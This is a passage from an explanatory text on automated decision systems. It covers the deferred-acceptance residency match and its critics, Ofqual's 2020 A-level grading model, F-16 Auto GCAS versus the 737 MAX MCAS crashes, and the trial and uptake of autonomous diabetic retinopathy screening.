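2. Ben applies to Harbour, which prefers him to Chloe. It holds Ben and rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to Valley, which holds her. Nobody has a further application to make, so the three held applications become final.

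Ana goes to City, Ben to Harbour and Chloe to Valley. The acceptance is "deferred" because a hospital commits to nobody until the end, and can drop the applicant it is holding if it prefers a later one.

A matching is stable if no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have. In symbols, write $\mu(a)$ for applicant $a$'s hospital and $\mu(h)$ for hospital $h$'s applicant. A pair $(a,h)$ blocks the matching if

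$$h \succ_a \mu(a) \quad\text{and}\quad a \succ_h \mu(h),$$

where $\succ_a$ means "$a$ prefers". A stable matching has no blocking pair (and gives nobody a partner they refused to list). Ben would rather be at City, but City prefers Ana. Chloe would rather be at Harbour, but Harbour prefers Ben. Ana has her first choice, so no pair blocks.

The same reasoning works for any number of single applicants. Applicants work down their lists, so anyone who prefers another hospital to the one they got must already have applied there and been turned down for somebody the hospital ranked higher. Hospitals only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so at the end that hospital still has somebody it ranks above the person it turned down. The procedure must end because no applicant applies to the same hospital twice.

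Stability matters in practice because a blocking pair has a reason to ignore the official result and make a private deal. Roth and Peranson report that centralised matches succeed most often when their results are stable.

### Who can safely tell the truth

The example has a second stable matching, in which Ana goes to Harbour, Ben to Valley and Chloe to City. Every hospital gets its first choice, and every applicant does worse than in the first matching. This matching results when the hospitals make the offers and the applicants hold them.

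Gale and Shapley proved that when applicants do the applying, each gets the best hospital they could have in any stable matching. Suppose a hospital rejects an applicant who is paired with it in some stable matching, and that this is the first such rejection. The hospital must prefer a rival, who has so far been rejected only by hospitals they could not have in any stable matching. In the stable matching that pairs the rejected applicant with this hospital, the rival must therefore be somewhere they like less. The rival and the hospital would then prefer each other to their assigned matches, so the matching would not be stable, and no such rejection can occur.

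Applicants can also report their true preferences without risk. Ben loses nothing by trying City first, because when he reaches Harbour in the second round, it treats him as if he had applied at the start. If hospitals had accepted people permanently in each round, Harbour would already have taken Chloe and Ben would have ended up at Valley, so he would have done better to hide his real preference and rank Harbour first.

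Hospitals have no such protection. Suppose that City lists only Chloe, claiming it would rather stay empty than take anyone else. It rejects Ana and Ben, who both apply to Harbour. Harbour keeps Ana, turns Ben away and drops Chloe. Ben and Chloe then apply to Valley, which keeps Ben, so Chloe applies to City. By misreporting, City gets its first choice instead of its second. The trick is risky, because if Chloe had left City off her list, City would have had no new doctor. Letting the hospitals make the offers wouldn't fully solve the problem, since applicants could then gain by shortening their lists, and a hospital with several places might still gain by misreporting.

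### The couples problem

By the mid-1990s many medical students suspected that the match favoured hospitals. The algorithm mostly had hospitals make the offers, and students were discussing how to game it. In 1995 the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the non-profit that runs the match, commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants apply to hospitals. Roth and Peranson built it, and the NRMP first used it in March 1998.

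They couldn't use Gale and Shapley's procedure unchanged, because some applicants are couples who want posts near each other and rank pairs of hospitals. Suppose that City rejects Dan in order to hold Ana, whose husband is held by Harbour. Harbour then rejects the husband for someone it prefers. The couple moves on to its next pair of hospitals, so Ana withdraws from City, which now wishes it had kept Dan. The proof of stability assumed that a hospital loses a held applicant only to one it prefers, which isn't always true when couples can withdraw together.

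When some doctors apply as couples, there may be no stable matching. In such markets, no algorithm can both find a stable matching whenever one exists and ensure that everyone does best by reporting their preferences truthfully.

The new algorithm adds applicants gradually and repairs instabilities as they appear. When a couple's move leaves a post empty, the algorithm looks for applicants who would rather have that post, and whom the hospital would rather have, and lets them apply again. These repairs can repeat endlessly, so the program checks for loops. Adding couples after single applicants produced the fewest loops. Roth and Peranson also avoided random ordering so that the same lists always give the same result.

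To see how much the missing guarantees mattered, they reran the match on the real lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, which had 20,000 to 25,000 applicants a year. They found a stable matching every time. The new algorithm gave a different post to only about 0.1% of applicants, 91 people over the five years, and 65 of them preferred the new result. It changed the outcome for about 0.5% of hospital programmes.

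They also tested whether applicants or hospital programmes could gain by shortening their lists, as City did. In any year, at most 22 applicants could have gained under the old algorithm, and at most 9 under the new one. For hospital programmes, the upper limits were 23 and 36.

The figures are so small because applicants interview for only a few posts. In a simulated market with 1,000 applicants and 1,000 single posts, where everyone ranks everyone and preferences are unrelated, more than 90% of applicants get a different post depending on which side makes the offers. But if each applicant has only 15 interviews in a market of more than 10,000, the share falls below 0.1%. The reruns relied on real lists, which might already have been dishonest. The simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know the true preferences.

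In a market without couples, the case for safety is a proof. The real match includes couples, whose moves can also upset the results of single applicants, so the case for its safety relies on tests against past lists. These tests are weaker than a proof, but they check the program on real cases.

### What the match leaves unsettled

The match has roughly doubled in size since those tests. For 2026, NRMP (2026) counted 48,050 applicants who submitted final lists and 44,344 posts, of which the algorithm filled 93.5%. At least one partner matched in 93% of the 1,258 couples who took part, according to a later release (NRMP, 2026). As a fallback, unmatched applicants apply for the remaining posts in a supplemental round, which raised the share of posts filled to 99.3%.

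About one applicant in five had no first-year post when the algorithm finished. In a market without couples, every stable matching leaves the same people unmatched, so a different one wouldn't have helped them. They needed more posts, or a hospital willing to rank them.

The main political objection is about pay. The House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), an interim staff report, argues that the match is a monopoly that holds wages down. The report puts average pay for residents at $66,712, about half the median for nurse practitioners, and says that over 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same starting salary. An applicant who refuses the assigned post may be banned from future matches for one to three years, or permanently. Congress exempted the match from antitrust claims in 2004, and the report recommends that Congress consider ending the exemption.

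NRMP (2025) replies that it doesn't set salaries or stop applicants from negotiating. It attributes low pay to federal funding rules and a surplus of applicants. The point about negotiating is weak, because applicants have no job offer to bargain over before the result is out, and little to bargain with afterwards, when they have to accept the hospital the program picked.

Economists have tested the wage claim in theory and in practice. Bulow and Levin (2006), in *Matching and Price Competition*, modelled hospitals that set one salary for a post before they know who will fill it. In their model, wages were lower and more alike than in a competitive market. *Competitive Wages in a Match with Ordered Contracts* found that this result doesn't hold when a hospital can offer several contracts and choose the order in which it tries to fill them, as the real match allows.

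Comparisons between real markets give the objection less support. Some specialist training posts use a match and others don't, and according to *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match*, studies of them found no association between a match and low salaries. The paper suggests that salaries are low because residents prefer particular programmes, and a hospital that everyone wants to train at can fill its places without paying more. A judge also dismissed a separate lawsuit over the pharmacists' residency match, at least for now, finding that the graduates hadn't shown that hospitals and the professional body worked together to hold pay down (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Judge Tosses Suit Over Pharmacy Match Program, For Now*).

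Ending a match can cause problems too. After gastroenterologists abandoned theirs in the late 1990s, hospitals signed contracts earlier each year, often with offers that expired quickly, and hired more locally (Niederle and Roth, 2007, *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement, Wages, and Hiring Practices*).

The match is probably not the main reason residents earn so little. But stability could not have shown whether the match lowers pay, because a stable matching takes the salaries on offer as given. The proof covers only the step from lists to assignments. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, observes that electronic forms have flooded the earlier application and interview stages, where people still make the decisions.

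### Grades without an exam

A-levels are the exams that pupils in England sit at about 18, and most university offers depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled them because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked each school to judge what grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank all its pupils taking that subject.

Ministers wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, but the teachers' grades would have raised the share of grades at A or A* (the top grade) from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Ofqual therefore built a model that relied on the rankings and, for most pupils, ignored the grades. Teachers can't inflate rankings as they can grades, because moving one pupil up means moving another down.

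The model first worked out how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. Let $C_k$ be the share of the school's recent pupils who got grade $k$, usually over three years. Let $q_k$ be the share that national patterns predict for this year's class from its earlier exam results, and $p_k$ the share that they predict for the previous classes. If $r$ is the proportion of this year's class whose earlier results Ofqual could trace, the predicted share was

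$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

Suppose 10% of a school's past biology pupils got an A*. National patterns would have predicted 12% for those classes, and they predict 17% for this one because its pupils have stronger earlier results. Ofqual has those earlier results for 80% of the pupils. The new share is $10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 14\%$, or three or four pupils in a class of 25. The model then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, before a final adjustment to keep the national totals in line.

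Each step is reasonable as a forecast for a whole class, but the effect on one pupil could be harsh. If nobody at the school had got an A* in biology for three years, and this year's class had similar earlier results, the formula predicted no A* grades, and even an outstanding pupil ranked first was very unlikely to get one. If the school's record implied one fail, the pupil ranked last could receive it even though the teachers expected a pass.

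Results from a few past pupils are a poor guide to how the next few will do, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size by combining this year's pupil numbers with those from past years. In classes of five or fewer, pupils received the grades their teachers gave them. Between 5 and 15, the model combined teachers' grades with its own predictions, and above 15 it used only its predictions and the ranking of pupils. The system therefore had operating limits, as defined earlier, and escalated cases outside them to teachers.

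But this statistical precaution, though sensible, made the results less fair. Teachers tended to give higher grades than the model did, so pupils in small classes had an advantage, and private schools have more small classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

Pupils received their grades on 13 August. According to Ofqual, 39.1% of them were below the teachers' assessments. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.3% of all grades were two lower and 0.2% were three lower. Only 2.2% were higher than the teachers' assessments.

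Universities had already begun to turn applicants away. Pupils protested, and lawyers prepared challenges that drew partly on legal rights against automated decisions. Scotland had dropped a similar scheme two days before the English results came out. The government promised that pupils could appeal using a mock exam result. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on 15 August but suspended them within hours. On 17 August it agreed to give each pupil the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

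### Right in total, wrong for a pupil

The teachers' grades were not a reliable standard either. They were too high as a group, so many of the 39.1% had probably received close to the grade they would have earned in an exam, but nobody could tell which pupils those were.

Ofqual had tested its model by using it to predict the 2019 results and comparing the predictions with the real grades. Schools hadn't ranked their pupils in 2019, so the test ranked them by their actual exam marks. It therefore couldn't measure how often teachers would put pupils in the wrong order, and even with this advantage the model got the exact grade wrong for a large minority.

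The model did meet its goal of keeping the national spread of grades close to earlier years, but national figures can't show whether an individual pupil's grade is wrong. If two pupils in different towns had their grades swapped, those figures would stay the same. In the match, a mistaken swap can usually be detected. Only two of the six possible ways to assign Ana, Ben and Chloe are stable, and anyone with the lists can find a blocking pair in each of the other four.

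The two systems also used different information about each person. Ana's result depended on her own list and on the judgment of hospitals that had interviewed her. An English pupil's grade depended on a teacher's ranking and the results of older pupils at the same school, and the pupil had no way to add evidence in time. An appeal needs evidence about the individual that the first decision missed. Mock exam results were poor evidence, since schools had held mocks under different conditions and some hadn't held any. Ofqual arranged real exams for the autumn, but most university courses had started by then.

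## Automatic recovery in fighter jets and the Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot diving towards a hillside may have only seconds to react, so the US Air Force lets software take control of its F-16 fighters without waiting for anyone's approval. The Air Force credits this software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with saving a dozen pilots since 2014. Boeing also let software move the controls of its 737 MAX airliner. That software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

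### How the aircraft pulls itself up

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Sometimes the pilot has passed out because a hard turn drained blood from their brain. In other cases the pilot is awake but no longer knows which way is up.

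Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how the recovery works.

1. The software takes the aircraft's position and motion from its existing navigation equipment.
2. It scans a stored map of ground heights ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance.
3. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, allowing for a short delay, the aircraft's weight and the thrust available.
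4. When that path would only just clear the ground, an autopilot takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot gets control back.

The software projects the recovery path because pilots often point a fighter at the ground on purpose, for example to attack a target. What matters is whether they can still pull out. For an aircraft at constant speed $v$ in a dive of angle $\gamma$ over flat ground, a 5-g pull uses up a height of

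$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{5-\cos\gamma}{4}.$$

At 250 metres per second, the aircraft loses about 210 metres of height recovering from a 30° dive and 750 metres from a 60° dive. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses about 335 and 970 metres. No fixed altitude would therefore work as a trigger. A recovery triggered at 500 metres would start more than a second early in the shallow dive and far too late in the steep one.

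### Why a warning is not enough

Earlier systems warned the pilot and left the recovery to them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that this didn't prevent enough crashes because an unconscious pilot cannot respond and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. A pilot who is upside down without knowing it will pull the aircraft towards the ground, which is why the automatic recovery starts with a roll.

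Warnings also have to come earlier, to give the pilot time to react. If the pilot in the 30° dive needs two seconds, the alarm has to sound at about 585 metres instead of 335. Fighter pilots regularly fly in that range deliberately, so many of the alarms would be false and pilots would learn to distrust them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* that operators of light aircraft also often ignore or disable ground warnings that go off too readily.

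A warning can work if the aircraft is high enough. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. A pilot flying alongside called him over the radio until he regained consciousness and pulled up, according to *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026). He would probably have died if the dive had started at 5,000 feet.

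### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements. First, the system must do no harm, which means acting only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. Second, it must not impede the pilot. Third, it must avoid collisions, even though that is its whole purpose. The order makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. If it kept interrupting their flying, many would turn it off, and it would then prevent no collisions.

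The requirement not to impede the pilot largely determines when the system activates. To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The researchers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget". Lyons and colleagues define it as the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground.

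Write $T$ for the time left until that last moment, $N$ for the nuisance budget and $U$ for the margin needed to cover errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot. The recovery should start when

$$U \le T \le N.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots accept a recovery only in the last 2 seconds and the errors add up to 1.2 seconds. The system can then start anywhere between 2 and 1.2 seconds before it is too late. If the errors added up to 3 seconds, no moment would satisfy both conditions. Under the ranking, the designers should then accept some crashes that the system could have prevented rather than interrupt pilots who are in no danger. A better map would remove the conflict by reducing $U$.

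Waiting also reduces unnecessary recoveries. Most pilots who are awake and know where they are will have pulled up by the last second or two, so a pilot who is still diving then probably needs help and is likely to die if the system doesn't act.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. They also found reasons to worry that pilots might trust it too much. The pilot's display shows two arrows that close on each other as a recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. The safety case depends on pilots flying as they did without the system.

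### Tests, rescues and losses

By 2009 an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 pilots. The system had also saved the aircraft from a real crash in 1995. Skoog then set out a further programme to prepare the technology for ordinary squadrons. It covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, vertical dives and inverted flight. Crews simulated every run beforehand. The first runs left the pilot at least 4 seconds to recover by hand, and the crews planned to reduce this gradually to 1.5 seconds.

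That programme produced more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Later teams there adjusted the predictions to protect pilots in more situations with fewer unnecessary activations. By the rule of three, even 2,000 recoveries without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.15%. The runs were also repeated at the same few peaks, a narrow sample of the places where pilots fly.

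The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. An Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it saved two pilots within four months. One was making a steep gun attack on a ground target when the aircraft pulled up at the last possible second. In 2016 a student in Arizona passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The aircraft rolled upright and began to climb, and he woke in time to pull up harder. According to Air Combat Command, his instructor didn't know whether the student or the software had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording.

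The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, published by the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, puts the figures at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

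Each rescue is convincing on its own, because the system acts only when the pilot has almost no time left. But neither count comes with a figure for unnecessary recoveries, or for equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. AFRL's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes is an estimate of its capability, not its success rate in service. Other forces evidently find the record persuasive. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

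Auto GCAS depends on other equipment in the aircraft. An F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff, and within half a minute both its main navigation system and Auto GCAS had failed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The same fault had disabled both the instruments that show the aircraft's orientation and the system meant to rescue a disoriented pilot. The pilot ejected and the aircraft crashed.

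Taiwan lost an F-16 on the night of 6 January 2026, after the pilot reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the aircraft had no Auto GCAS because its older analogue controls make installation difficult. The loss led to calls for faster installation. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the computer the pilot reported as faulty, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

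### A small correction that Boeing made larger

The 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, the engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like the previous model so that existing 737 pilots could fly it without simulator training. MCAS countered the engines' effect by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

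MCAS acted on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has one sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In Boeing's early design, MCAS also required a high g-force before it acted, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6°. In test flights, Boeing then found a similar handling problem at low speed, where g-forces are normal. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5°, about half of the stabiliser's nose-down range.

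The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation within seconds and correct it as they would any other stabiliser fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

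### Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air accident in October 2019. A day before the crash, engineers had replaced the aircraft's left sensor with a second-hand one. A repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly, so it read 21° too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. They didn't mention using the switches when they reported the fault.

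Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning, 29 October 2018. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout the flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to lower the nose. The captain raised it again with the thumb switches on his control column, but MCAS could restart five seconds after each correction. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

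The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manuals and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. An alert should have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge.

Boeing and the FAA then told pilots to respond to this kind of fault with the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving a false reading of about 75° just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew used the switches as instructed. This disconnected the stabiliser's motor, so the crew could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn.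 The crew reconnected the motor and briefly raised the nose, but MCAS activated again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau concluded in December 2022 that repeated MCAS commands, based on the false reading, were the most probable cause. The American safety board agreed about MCAS but thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The American board and its French counterpart also said that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce power. That criticism matters for pilot training, but it also shows how much skill the crew needed to override MCAS while handling several alarms at once.

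### Changes before the 737 MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. In November 2020 the FAA allowed it to return once airlines had made a series of changes:

- MCAS compares both sensors, and the software disables it for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°.
- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It cannot move the stabiliser so far that a pilot is unable to hold the nose up with the control column alone.
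- The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft, and pilots train for an MCAS fault in a simulator.

The FAA also required revised emergency checklists, rerouted stabiliser wiring and a test flight of each aircraft before it carried passengers.

### Sensors, authority and the cost of acting wrongly

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS before the grounding | MCAS since 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
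| Data used | Navigation data and a terrain map, with checks for faults | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors that must agree |
| Limit on authority | A roll and a 5-g climb, until the ground is clear | Up to 2.5° of stabiliser movement, repeatedly | One movement each time, within what the pilot can counter |
| Override | The pilot can stop the recovery | Thumb switches interrupt it and cutout switches stop it | The control column is also strong enough |
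| Likely result of a false activation | An unwanted climb | Repeated dives | One push that the pilot can hold |

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's existing equipment, and a single electrical fault can disable it, so more sensors alone don't explain why it is safer than MCAS. When its data disappeared in South Korea, it did nothing, which left the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system. MCAS received a wrong reading and acted on it. Checking for wrong readings is harder than checking for missing ones, and usually requires a second source.

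Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on 1 flight in 100,000. If MCAS requires two independent sensors to agree, both will be wrong on only about 1 flight in 10 billion. However, MCAS will be unavailable on about 1 flight in 50,000, because either sensor can now disable it. This calculation doesn't hold if the same cause can make both sensors fail. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed away from Bilbao. The flight computers used the two that agreed and pushed the nose down until the crew switched off part of the system.

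A limit on a system's authority protects people when such checks fail, but only if it applies to the system's total effect. MCAS had a limit on each movement, but repeated movements could still use up the whole nose-down range. A limit of this kind is weaker than the caps on a delegate's decisions discussed earlier, which work only if the delegate cannot decide again. Since 2020, the limit has been based on what a pilot can physically counter, so it still works if the software is wrong about everything else.

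Pilots' ability to override the system also depends on circumstances. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving the nose down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling. That left the Lion Air crew to diagnose a system nobody had told them about. The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches but couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand after using them. An F-16 pilot can stop a recovery at any time, as Airforce Technology reports, without first working out why it started. An unconscious pilot can't use the override, so the software also has to recover the aircraft correctly without it.

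An unnecessary dive is much more dangerous than an unnecessary climb. A climb might spoil an attack or, at worst, bring the aircraft close to another one, but it normally takes the pilot away from the ground. A dive soon after takeoff can kill everyone on board. LeClair and colleagues draw the same distinction in their proposed rules for light aircraft, where they count an activation as a mere nuisance only if nobody has to intervene to prevent something worse.

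MCAS also provided much less benefit when it worked than automatic recovery does in a fighter. European regulators later flew the 737 MAX with MCAS switched off and found it stable, with no tendency to pitch up, so switching MCAS off whenever the sensors disagreed would have been a safe fallback from the start. Switching off the recovery system is not a safe fallback in a fighter seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot, because the aircraft will crash unless the system acts.

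## Eye screening for diabetes without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy usually takes years to damage a person's sight, so there is time for a second opinion, unlike when an aircraft is diving. High blood sugar weakens the small vessels of the retina, which leak and bleed, often before the patient notices anything. More than 24,000 Americans lose their vision to the disease each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

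The trial tested IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which decides whether a patient in an ordinary clinic needs to see an eye specialist. In April 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images. A doctor still receives the result and arranges the referral.

### From photograph to result

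1. A member of staff photographs each eye twice, with one picture centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision.
2. The software checks within seconds whether the photographs show the right area in good focus and light. If they don't, the operator tries again.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and tries up to three more times.
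4. Once the photographs pass, separate detectors look for bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into one result.
5. The clinic receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen them again in 12 months, as Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports.

If the photographs never pass the quality check, the software gives no result, and the clinic must retest the patient or refer them. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, warns that an unreadable eye may have cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients with unreadable photographs had diabetic retinopathy, so sending all 33 home would have missed those 10 cases.

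The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only one model of camera. The software automatically enforces the limit on image quality, but staff have to check that the other conditions are met, for example by asking patients whether a doctor has already found retinopathy.

### What the trial measured

The trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care clinics in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx, which made the software, paid for the study, and its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, led it. To limit this conflict of interest, an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it and the results until the end.

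For the reference standard, certified photographers used different equipment to take wider, three-dimensional pictures and scan the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the pictures by majority vote, without knowing the software's result. They looked for "more than mild" retinopathy or swelling of the macula.

The software flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. The trial deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, and its main results are adjusted for this.

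| Measure | Result | Target | Level the trial had to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags | 87.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software clears | 90.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The last column matters because the paper reports that the software exceeded its targets. The best estimates did, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The formal test only had to show that sensitivity was above 75%.

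Photographs were good enough for a result in 96.1% of patients, though about a third needed more than one attempt and nearly a quarter needed eye drops. Almost identical software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, so a clinic relying on that figure would expect to miss 3 in 100 patients with the disease instead of about 13. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter reference standard, the inexperienced photographers and the less selected patients.

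Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, they found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases when they examined the eye directly. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software could match an ordinary examination without being nearly perfect.

### What 1,000 patients would experience

The trial recruited some patients because they had high blood sugar. Among the other 500 patients analysed, 97 (about 19%) had the disease. The table applies the trial's results to 1,000 patients, first with a disease rate of 20% and then with 5%, as a clinic with healthier patients might have. It assumes that 4% of patients have unreadable photographs and that the disease is as common among them as among the rest.

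| Outcome | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs unreadable, referred | 40 | 40 |
| Disease found, referred | 167 | 42 |
| No disease, referred anyway | 71 | 85 |
| Disease missed, told to return in a year | 25 | 6 |
| No disease, told to return in a year | 697 | 827 |

Of the patients the software flags, 70% have the disease at the higher rate but only a third do at the lower rate, although the software is equally accurate in both cases.

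The harm to the 25 missed patients depends on how advanced their disease is. In the trial, the software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form. But it missed four of the 51 patients in whom the readers found sight-threatening disease using both the pictures and the retinal scans.

The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and the next screening gives another chance to find it. But repeat screenings aren't fully independent. When researchers photographed 24 people ten times each, 23 got the same result every time, so a patient missed this year may be missed again next year unless the disease has become easier to see. The patient also has to come back, and most people in the US don't keep to the screening schedule.

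### Whether patients reach a specialist

Later trials tested whether an immediate result improves care. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to screening at their diabetes appointment or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% in the second. Much of the difference must come from convenience, since the first group was already in the clinic. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal result, 16 went on to see a specialist. The participants were younger than the adults for whom the FDA had authorised the software, so the trial is better evidence of attendance than of accuracy at that age.

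A trial of AI-supported screening in Rwanda tested the value of speed more directly. It randomly assigned 275 patients who needed a referral to get their results immediately from the AI or later from human graders. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, reports that 51.5% of those who got immediate results attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who got them later.

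In Bangladesh, Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without the software (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour with it and 1.14 without it, a gain of 40%. At Johns Hopkins in the United States, the share of patients with diabetes who had their eyes tested rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the software than at those that didn't (Huang, Channa and colleagues, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, 2024). Those clinics weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. Abràmoff is also an author of the youth, Bangladesh and Johns Hopkins studies.

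The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the software, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. That figure doesn't show how many patients they screen. Competitors have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Most of the paper's authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

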